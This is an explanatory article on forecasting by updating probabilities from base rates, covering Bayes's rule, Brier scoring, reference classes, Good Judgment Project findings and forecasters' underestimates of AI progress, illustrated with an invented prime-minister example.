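# Updating Forecasts from Base Rates: How to Start, Revise, Check and Act on a Probability

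## What it means to forecast by updating

Forecasting by updating means putting a probability on a future event, then revising it as evidence comes in and the deadline approaches. For example, a forecaster might say in January that a prime minister has a 20% chance of leaving office before the end of December. The forecaster can revise that figure on any day until the prime minister leaves or the year ends.

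A forecaster who can revise gives a series of probabilities rather than one, and keeping yesterday's figure is as much a judgement as changing it. The passage of time can also make a forecast wrong, even if nothing has happened. For example, a question about whether a leader will stay in office until the end of the year covers twelve months in January but less than two in November, so a probability that was sensible in January may need to change.

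A forecaster can start from a *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened among past cases of a given kind. Those cases are the *reference class*. Suppose that in comparable countries, the prime minister in office at the start of a year lost the job before the year ended in 10 of 50 past cases. The base rate is 20%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about this prime minister can use it as the *starting probability*, which statisticians call the prior.

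An *update* is a change to a forecast already on record, and its *magnitude* is the size of the change. Entering the same number again is a *confirmation*. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the terms with a question about whether Bashar al-Assad would stop being president of Syria by May 2020. An imaginary forecaster starts at 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and then drops to 9%. That makes one confirmation and two updates, of 20 and 36 percentage points, with an average magnitude of 28.

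### Bayes's rule in odds form

Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast, and the arithmetic is easiest in *odds*: the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Bayes's rule then takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. To see where the formula comes from, write H for the event and E for the evidence. The ordinary form of Bayes's rule gives two equations:

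P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

P(not H given E) = P(not H) × P(E given not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence, which is often hard to estimate. This leaves the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

A week into January, the prime minister's junior coalition partner threatens to leave. The forecaster judges that 30% of prime ministers who will lose office within the year face such a threat at this stage, compared with 10% of those who will survive. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds of the prime minister losing office rise from 0.25 to 0.75. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the new forecast is 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

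The threat is three times as common among prime ministers who lose office within the year as among those who survive it, but this prime minister is still more likely than not to last the year. With a starting probability of 5%, the same threat would have raised the forecast to only about 14%. The forecaster has to judge the 30% and the 10%, and if those judgements are wrong, the forecast will be poor even if the arithmetic is correct.

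### Scoring a forecast that changes

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who said 75% for something that then happened scores (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625. Calculated this way, scores on a yes-or-no question range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

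The Brier score has a second version that is easy to confuse with the first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors on every possible outcome, so the forecaster above is also penalized for the 25% on "no". Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, work through this same case and get 0.125. On a yes-or-no question, the second version is always double the first, and it runs from 0 to 2. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. The scores below use the 0-to-2 scale, as did the Good Judgment Project, the research team whose data underlie much of what psychologists know about updating.

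Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Squaring also means that forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, the expected score is 2 × [p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²]. The slope of that expression with respect to f is 4(f − p), which is zero only where f equals p, so reporting a number above or below p makes the expected score worse. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a scoring system that gave forecasters no reason to hedge, because they had been hedging to suit whatever system their superiors applied.

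His paper also shows why the base rate is a natural starting point. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Saying 20% every time scores a worse 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and the gap between 0.42 and 0.19 measures how much the forecaster's knowledge of particular days improved the score.

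The Good Judgment Project scored changing forecasts by computing a score for every day a question stayed open, carrying each forecast forward until the forecaster replaced it, and averaging the daily scores. Suppose two people both start with a 20% chance that the prime minister will leave office. On day 200 the governing party splits. One of them moves to 60%, but the other has stopped paying attention and stays at 20%. The prime minister resigns on day 300. Each day at 20% scores 1.28 and each day at 60% scores 0.32, where lower is better. The forecaster who updated averages 0.96, compared with 1.28 for the other.

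The second forecaster's score is still poor, because 200 days at 20% stay in the average. Updating can also make a score worse. If the prime minister stays in office until the end of December, the forecaster who moved to 60% ends the year on about 0.37 and the one who forgot the question on 0.08. But if 60% was the right figure after the split, a day at 60% scores 0.48 on average, compared with 0.80 for a day at 20%. Under daily scoring, a *stale forecast*, one left unchanged although time or news has made it out of date, worsens the score on average every day it stands, so a well-judged update helps from the day the forecaster makes it.

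Forecasters also cannot withdraw a forecast on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the project. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that people would otherwise delete the forecasts that were going badly. In the original project, waiting until the answer was clear did not help either. For the days before a person's first forecast on a question, the project filled in the average score of the other forecasters working under the same conditions. Good Judgment Open gives no score for those days.

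A good score depends on both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster can have some of one and little of the other. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain was more frequent when the forecaster gave it a higher probability, but it fell only about half the time when the forecaster said 80% or more. Analysts usually measure the two by splitting the Brier score into parts, but this method does not carry over readily to forecasts that people revise (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*).

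### From the laboratory to the tournament

Psychologists began comparing people's judgments with Bayes's rule in earnest in the 1960s. Three experiments in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) varied the starting probabilities, the amount of data and how informative each item of data was. Subjects usually revised their probabilities less than the rule prescribes. This shortfall was smaller when each item was less informative, but it did not depend on the starting probabilities or the amount of data.

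Ward Edwards reviewed this line of work in a 1968 chapter, *Conservatism in human information processing*. People's opinions changed in an orderly way, roughly in proportion to the Bayesian answer, but by too little. They typically needed between two and five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should have. Edwards thought this was mainly because people understood what each observation meant on its own but failed to combine them correctly.

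Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported what looks like the opposite result in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told one group of 85 people that a psychologist's brief descriptions of men came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group of 86 that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. Under Bayes's rule, each description's likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels when their odds are compared. The second group's odds should therefore be (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44 times the first group's, however informative the description is. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, which makes the second group's odds roughly 1.2 times the first's.

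The subjects understood the base rates. Without a sketch, the two groups answered 30% and 70%. But when the sketch was written to give no clue to the man's job (he was 30, married, able, motivated and popular with colleagues), the median answer in both groups was 50%. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by resemblance, asking how much the man sounds like an engineer, and ignore the base rate once they have any description of him.

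In one set of experiments, people stayed too close to the starting probability, and in the other they almost ignored it. Both errors break the same rule. Neither set of tasks was much like following a real question in the news for months, so the experiments left open which error, if either, matters more to working forecasters.

The first evidence from politics came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran small forecasting tournaments from 1984 to 2003 with 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. He summarizes their 28,000 predictions in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* and calls the results sobering. The experts often did only slightly better than chance and usually did worse than simple extrapolation. Those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues. Experts who drew on many ideas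 (Tetlock's "foxes") did better than those with one big theory ("hedgehogs").

The study does not prove that experts are no better than dart-throwers, though it has that reputation. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that it gave participants no reason to do their best, because Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity and there were no public winners or losers. It measured how experts ordinarily perform and left open how good forecasting can get.

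The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, took up that question in 2011 by launching a four-year tournament. A National Academy of Sciences report had urged the community to track systematically how accurate its analysts' probabilities were. According to *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, IARPA's page for the programme behind the tournament, the aim was to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely through new ways to collect, weight and combine many people's judgements. Five research groups competed on the same questions under the same Brier scoring. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

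### The Good Judgment Project and its superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, and began its first year with 2,246 people. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and 76% were US citizens. They received $150 for the first year if they forecast on enough questions, regardless of accuracy. Because the volunteers were educated and self-selected, their results may not apply to people in general.

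Over those two years they forecast 199 outcomes. Questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102, and forecasters could revise as often as they liked. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, which is close to the invented example here.

The project was also an experiment that randomly assigned people to different kinds of training or to none, and to work alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market, where participants trade on outcomes. Random assignment let the researchers test whether training or teamwork itself improved accuracy. People who revised often tended to score better, but the researchers could not test whether this habit, or any other that people chose for themselves, caused the improvement. The data have stayed in use long after the project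 because IARPA (2017) released millions of its forecasts to the public.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that the project's best formula for combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the plain average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. These figures are for a weighted and adjusted crowd, so the 60% doesn't measure what a person gains by learning to update. The researchers credit the statistical combining with a 35% improvement over simple averaging, and better recruits, training and teamwork with about 10% each.

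*Superforecasters* were the most accurate 2% of the project's forecasters each season. The project invited them to join small elite teams for the next season. The first group had 60 people, the top five from each of twelve experimental conditions, split into five teams of twelve. The experts whom the researchers consulted beforehand disagreed sharply about the idea. If the top scores were mostly luck, these people would fall back towards the average in the second year.

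On questions open for at least a month, second-year superforecasters had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 in a question's first week and 0.07 in its last. Ordinary teams averaged about 0.39 and 0.16, and untrained people working alone 0.46 and 0.26. The superforecasters were well ahead in the first week, before most of the news had arrived, so good first forecasts must account for part of their lead. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper from the project, reports that they stayed accurate for two years in a row.

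Individual superforecasters were less consistent than the group. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, reports that roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next. The superforecasters' performance is also confounded by their talented teammates and flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues say they do not know how well the same people would have done without the title, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

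The project chose superforecasters by their scores and did not require them to update in any particular way. Some volunteers changed their habits to qualify. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* follows one of them, Warren Hatch, who copied the top performers by writing out his reasons and revising his forecasts as news arrived. He was invited to become a superforecaster in the second year. The superforecaster title is still given now that the tournament is over, but no longer for accuracy alone, as Good Judgment Open also looks for useful comments and collegiality.

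## Choosing a reference class and a starting probability

A forecaster's first probability affects the score from the day they submit it, before most of the news arrives. To estimate it from past cases, the forecaster states the question exactly, lists several reference classes, counts the cases and events in each, converts each class's counts into a probability for the period the question covers, and compares the results.

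A precisely worded question makes clear what counts as an event. A prime minister may announce a resignation in December and leave in January, or lose an election and stay on for weeks as a caretaker. If the question is about leaving office by 31 December, but the list of past cases includes prime ministers who had only announced their resignation by that date, the base rate will be too high.

Suppose the forecaster in the invented example now collects more data, covering eight parliamentary democracies for 20 years each. That makes 160 *country-years*, or single countries observed for one year. Prime ministers left office 32 times, so the rate is 32 / 160, or 0.20 exits per country-year.

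A rate is not quite a probability. A country can lose two prime ministers in one year, so a rate can exceed 1, but a probability cannot. To convert one to the other, assume that the risk is the same all year and split the year into months. The chance of an exit in any month is about 0.20 / 12, or 1.67%, and the chance of getting through all twelve is (1 − 0.0167)¹², or 81.7%. With shorter and shorter slices, that figure approaches e^(−0.20), or 81.9%, where e is the constant 2.718. In general:

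probability of at least one event in t years = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

If events occur independently at a constant rate of 0.20 a year, the probability of at least one is 18% over one year and 45% over three. Multiplying the rate by the number of years would instead give 60% for three years and an impossible 120% for six. The difference is small when events are rare. For example, a rate of 0.02 a year gives a one-year probability of 1.98%.

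The 20% in the earlier calculations was a share of prime ministers rather than a rate, so it was already a one-year probability and needed no conversion. The formula is useful when the question covers a different period, though its assumption of steady risk is only roughly true here. Prime ministers often leave around elections, so a forecaster with enough data would count election years separately.

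All of this assumes that the future will resemble the past. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a basketball player's next free throw, which most people would predict from the player's success rate so far. That is sensible only if the past rate is a guide to future throws, and we can't tell whether it is from the count of past throws alone.

### Estimating from few cases

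Sometimes the event has never happened in the reference class. If none of 20 similar prime ministers left within a year, the base rate is 0%, but a forecast of 0% is a bad idea because it gets the worst possible Brier score if the event happens. New evidence also can't raise the forecast, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero.

Two standard formulas avoid this. Laplace's rule adds one to the number of events and two to the number of cases, which gives 1/22, or 4.5%. Jeffreys's rule adds a half to the events and one to the cases, which gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

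Laplace's rule comes from treating every probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any cases. If the true probability is p, the chance of 20 cases without an event is (1 − p)²⁰, so small values of p fit the record better and get more weight. The weighted average of p is then:

∫ p(1 − p)²⁰ dp / ∫ (1 − p)²⁰ dp = (1/462) / (1/21) = 1/22

Jeffreys's rule starts with more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1, so a run of cases without an event brings the estimate closer to zero.

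Both rules are versions of one formula:

estimate = (events + m × g) / (cases + m)

Here g is a guess made before counting, and m is the number of cases the guess counts as. Both rules set g to 50%, with m equal to 2 for Laplace and 1 for Jeffreys, but 50% is too high a guess for a rare event. If similar events happen 1% of the time in some broader class, and the forecaster gives that figure the weight of ten cases, the estimate after 0 events in 20 cases is 0.1/30, or about 0.3%.

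So the same record can give estimates from 0.3% to 4.5%, depending on what the forecaster assumed at the start. With more events, the assumption matters much less. For 10 events in 50 cases, Laplace's rule gives 21.2% and Jeffreys's gives 20.6%, both close to the observed rate of 20%.

### When reference classes disagree

Any case belongs to many reference classes, and the event being forecast may be common in some and rare in others. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *Base rates and reference classes*, a forecasting lesson, illustrates it with a 2021 question about whether Joe Biden would complete his term as US president. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and leaving out the five terms that ended sooner raises the figure to 92%. Actuarial tables for someone aged 78 implied an 85% chance of surviving the term.

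The 92% figure is based on the same information as the 84% plus the time already served, so it is the better estimate. The 85% figure reflects Biden's age but covers only death, leaving out resignation and removal. A forecaster might reasonably combine the 92% with the 85%, but has no reason to give the 84% any weight.

The invented prime minister leads a coalition and has been in office for less than two years. The same 160 country-years give these results:

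| Reference class | Country-years | Exits | One-year probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prime ministers | 160 | 32 | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Leaders of coalitions | 50 | 14 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| In office under two years | 40 | 5 | 12% | 4% to 25% |
| Coalition leaders in office under two years | 12 | 3 | 22% | 5% to 52% |

The intervals account for chance variation in the count, but not for a badly chosen reference class. They are also probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that exits are independent, and one recession can bring down several governments.

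The last row fits this prime minister best, but its rate is the least precise, because three exits in 12 country-years could easily have been one or six. The first row gives a much more precise rate, but for prime ministers in general. Each feature a forecaster adds to the definition makes the remaining cases more similar and leaves fewer of them.

The formula for small counts can combine the two classes by pulling the small class's rate towards the large one's. If the overall rate of 0.20 counts as 20 country-years of data, the estimate for new coalition leaders is (3 + 20 × 0.20) / (12 + 20), or 0.22 exits a year, which is a probability of 20%. Counting the overall rate as five country-years gives 21%, and counting it as 40 gives 19%, so the weight makes little difference here.

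A forecaster can also start from the large class and treat each feature as evidence. If no country-year had more than one exit, coalitions were in power in 14 of the 32 country-years with an exit (44%) and 36 of the 128 without one (28%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.56, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.39 and the probability from 20% to 28%. This equals 14/50, the share for coalitions alone, because narrowing the class and updating on the feature that defines it are the same calculation. A forecaster who starts from the coalition figure and then raises the forecast because the government is a coalition would count the same evidence twice.

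Being new to office has a likelihood ratio of 0.57, and applying both ratios brings the forecast back down to 18%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that being new is equally informative for coalition leaders and everyone else. The direct count for new coalition leaders is 3 in 12, or 25%, which suggests this assumption may be wrong, but 12 country-years are too few to tell.

Averaging the first three rows of the table also gives 18%. This is quick but crude, because the classes overlap and some exits count more than once. All these methods give estimates between 18% and 20%, and the forecaster starts at 18%. The forecaster would have learned more if the estimates had disagreed, because a class that gave 60% would be a reason to examine how its members differ from the rest.

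### Evidence that past cases help

People forecasting their own projects tend to add up how long each step will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the *inside view* in a 1993 paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. Taking the *outside view* means setting the details aside and looking at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had once worked with a team on a school curriculum that took eight years to finish. After the team's members estimated 18 to 30 months, one of them, a curriculum expert, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.

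Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the outside view into a method called *reference class forecasting*. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version in which a city planning a subway collects comparable past projects, calculates how far each one's cost differed from its forecast, and compares its own plan with that distribution. If one in five past rail projects ran more than 50% over budget, a city that will accept a 20% risk of overspending should add 50% to its estimate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) calculates such additions from 172 roads, 46 rail projects and 34 fixed links (mostly bridges and tunnels).

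Planners first used the method in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), it produced a cost estimate of £400 million with a 20% risk of overrun. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists the UK, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places that have used it since. Finding past projects with valid data is the hardest and slowest part of using the method, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

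Wide use does not prove that reference class forecasting is accurate, and much of the case for it comes from people who developed it. They argue that the outside view usually produces more realistic estimates than the inside view when planners apply both with equal skill, but they concede that it can miss unprecedented outcomes. Construction may also suit the method unusually well, because some planners deliberately underestimate costs to get projects approved, and the method makes that harder. Tournament forecasters have no such motive, so they may gain less from it.

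In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) studied the reasons that tournament forecasters wrote down with their forecasts. One question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which is a first step toward estimating a base rate.

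The researchers trained a program on 100 pairs of rationales. One rationale in each pair contained a *comparison class*, their term for a reference class. The program then estimated the probability that each of tens of thousands of other rationales contained one. The researchers used only the first rationale that a person gave on each question, so the results are about starting probabilities rather than updates.

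Among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament, the use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18, compared with 0.12 for the length of the rationale. In the Good Judgment Project, across 1,948 yearly records, the correlation for comparison classes was 0.32, the highest of any feature measured. Comparison classes therefore account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the first data set and 10% in the second (the squares of the correlations).

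Even the 10% may overstate the benefit. The Good Judgment Project records mix untrained people working alone with superforecasters in teams, and the project had taught many of the better forecasters to look for comparison classes. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect teamwork or other parts of the training. The program also relied on words such as "year", "last" and "average", and its scores correlated at only 0.52 with human ratings, so it may partly have measured forecasters' tendency to use facts and figures.

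Still, the program's scores were a better guide to accuracy than the forecasters' own accounts. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class, and those answers had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's scores. A manager who wants to know whether forecasters use base rates would do better to read their reasoning than to ask them.

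### When a base rate deserves little weight

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold the idea that people neglect base rates. His argument covers both how people use base rates in experiments and how they should use them. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, the researchers supplied the base rate, but people outside the laboratory have to find one themselves. Koehler also argued that few tasks fit the simple framework researchers use to judge people's answers. Real base rates can be ambiguous because several classes apply, unreliable because the records are poor, or unstable because the world is changing. Someone who gives such a figure little weight is not necessarily making a mistake.

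Koehler also argued that people can sometimes ignore base rates without losing accuracy, because their other evidence already gives them the same information. The choice of reference class also makes little difference when the evidence is very strong. Suppose the prime minister announces a departure date in March, and that such an announcement is 1,000 times as likely if the prime minister will leave within the year as if not. A forecaster who started at 10% should now be at 99.1%, and one who started at 30% should be at 99.8%.

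Forecasters rarely have evidence like that on the first day, but an ambiguous base rate is still informative. The base rates in the table range from 12% to 24%, which leaves the exact starting probability open, but a forecaster who wants to start at 60% needs a very good reason.

Other scholars replied to Koehler in the same journal. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996) accepts much of the critique but defends Bayes's rule as a useful standard. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996) faults Koehler for paying too little attention to how a base rate's precision interacts with the choice of reference class, and to the possibility that the evidence supports no single probability. The 12 new coalition leaders are a good example of such evidence. A forecaster might be able to say only that the probability is between 5% and 50%, but a tournament requires one number, so the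 forecaster has to borrow from a larger class.

Koehler's point about instability is harder to answer, because if a rate is changing, collecting more years of data narrows the confidence interval around an outdated figure.

### How forecasters underestimated AI

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%.

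The tournament also covered three benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of 9.3% for MATH, 7.2% for MMLU and 20.1% for QuALITY. Experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Rapid progress in language models led to all four misses, so they are not independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four.

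*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar surprise. In an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters again underestimated benchmark progress the most. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

Perhaps these forecasters used the wrong reference class. AI had never won a gold medal, so a count of past successes would have been zero. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a course text, distinguishes between assuming a quantity will stay near its recent level and assuming it will keep changing at its recent rate. If a model's yearly scores have been 10, 20 and 30, the average is 20, but continuing the trend gives 40. Past yearly changes are also past cases, so a forecast from the trend still uses a base rate.

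The 2022 tournament offers some support for this answer. Individual forecasters did worse than a simple formula that extended the current trend, and even the group's median forecast did not beat it. But a formula that assumed no change also beat the individuals. The institute explains that many of the 38 questions resolved so far were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple formulas.

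A later survey gives better evidence that people can forecast AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research. On a cybersecurity test, they forecast 62% but the actual score was 82%. Epoch AI suspects this was partly because some of them did not extend the existing trend.

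But trends can mislead too. The same people expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

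Benjamin Todd (2026) describes the same difficulty in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been following trends, but progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He had to choose which stretch of history to extend, which is a reference class problem, and many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two rates.

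Forecasts about mathematics research missed by more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even that summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one within the year. Counting past solutions would have given a similar figure, since mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 26 years, or about 4% a year.

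A good track record may not protect against this kind of error. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes a hypothetical world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Until the catastrophe comes, which takes 50 years on average, a forecaster who always says 0% will score slightly better than one who correctly says 2%. Forecasters who earned their reputations while technology changed slowly may have learned to expect little change.

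Expecting faster change everywhere would not have fixed the problem, because the same superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology in the 2022 tournament. Their median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The choice of class therefore explains part of the failure in 2022, but no class of past cases would have shown that AI progress was about to speed up. A forecaster can allow for that by assigning a probability to each path progress might take. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing some test within a year if progress slows, 60% if the trend holds and 95% if it accelerates, and the forecaster gives these paths probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The forecast is 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 95%, or 55%. The probabilities of the three paths are a judgement,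 and past frequencies are only of limited help in making it.

For the prime minister, the level is probably a better guide than the trend. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI capabilities well by extending trends have done much worse on politics, where many of those methods do not apply or give the wrong answer. There is a long record of prime ministers losing office, and a forecaster who thinks the rate has changed can count the last ten years separately to check.

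## Revising when evidence arrives and when nothing happens

The invented prime minister starts the year with an 18% chance of losing office by 31 December. In the first week, the junior coalition partner threatens to leave. The forecaster estimates how often such an early threat occurs among prime ministers who lose office and among those who survive. The earlier figures of 30% and 10% give a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises them from 0.22 to 0.66, and the forecast from 18% to 40%.

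The likelihood ratio depends as much on how likely the evidence is if the event isn't coming as on how likely it is if the event is coming. Nicholas Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, gives an example from his work at the CIA in the 1970s. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel plans to attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges the minister 99% likely to say this if an attack is coming, but also 80% likely to say it if not. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.80, or 1.24, so the forecast rises only to 12%.

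Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes an earlier CIA test in which analysts supplied only likelihood ratios, and a computer updated the odds after each item of evidence. An analyst who thought a troop deployment twice as likely before a war as otherwise would enter 2/1. Zlotnick liked that analysts had to suppose each outcome true in turn, which gave them no reason to defend a conclusion already on record.

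If records exist, the forecaster can calculate the ratio from counts instead of estimating it by judgment. Suppose a coalition partner made an early threat in 4 of the 14 coalition country-years with an exit and in 4 of the 36 without one. Those shares are 29% and 11%, and their ratio is 2.6, close to the judged figure of 3.

The count should come from the same kind of case as the starting probability. Across all 160 country-years, the shares would be 4 in 32 and 4 in 128, a ratio of 4. That is too high for this forecaster. Only coalitions have partners who can threaten to leave, so the ratio reflects the extra risk of leading a coalition, which the starting probability already includes.

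We have assumed so far that the threat was made, but the forecaster may know of it only from a newspaper. Suppose the newspaper reports 90% of real threats and also reports a threat in 10% of the cases where there was none. It would then report a threat in 34% of the cases that end in a departure (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) and 18% of the others (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). The ratio drops to 1.9 and the forecast to 29%.

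Judging a source's reliability is hard because the judgement tends to depend on what the analyst already believes. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees in 1962 who said they had seen missiles near Havana. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish were inclined to doubt them. The prior odds already reflect how unlikely the claim seemed at the start, so an analyst who also lowers the likelihood ratio for that reason counts the improbability twice.

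### Counting the same news twice

Two days later, a second newspaper reports the threat. If it copied the first, it would have run the story whether or not the prime minister was going to last, so the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 40%. Applying another ratio of 3 to a copied report would wrongly turn odds of 2 to 3 into 2 to 1, raising the forecast to 67%.

To estimate the second ratio, the forecaster takes the first report as known and asks how often the second would follow it when the partner leaves and when the partner stays. Perhaps the second newspaper found its own source inside the partner's party. If 60% of threats that end in a departure get this kind of confirmation, and 50% of those that don't, the ratio is 1.2 and the forecast rises to 44%.

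A few questions help to tell whether two reports are independent:

- Do they go back to the same person, document or poll?
- Would the second have appeared without the first?
- If the first turned out to be false, would the second still be believable?
- Supposing the prime minister will survive, does the first report make the second less surprising? What about supposing the prime minister will go?

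The last question is closest to the mathematical condition for multiplying the ratios, which is that, given the outcome, knowing one report doesn't change the probability of the other.

Weak evidence can distort a forecast as much as strong evidence. Ten statements as weak as the Israeli finance minister's would raise a forecast from 10% to 48% if they were treated as independent. Schweitzer asked analysts to rate only one of any two items they saw as overlapping. This discards whatever the other item adds, but the loss is small when the two are nearly identical.

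Two events can also overlap without a common source. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. Compared with ordinary peace, the troop movement is strong evidence of an invasion. But after weeks of grim warnings and military alerts, the realistic alternative to invasion is no longer ordinary peace but heavy pressure that stops just short of invasion. Troops would probably move in that case too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. With hindsight, the movement will look like a warning that analysts missed. Similarly, a coalition partner bargaining for concessions may behave much like one about to walk out.

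### How precise a ratio can be

The ratio of 3 is a rough estimate because it rests on small counts. In the count above, 4 of the 14 exits and 4 of the 36 survivals followed a threat. If 5 exits and 3 survivals had followed one, the ratio would have been 4.3, which would raise a forecast of 18% to 48%. With 3 exits and 5 survivals, the ratio would have been 1.5 and the forecast would rise only to 25%.

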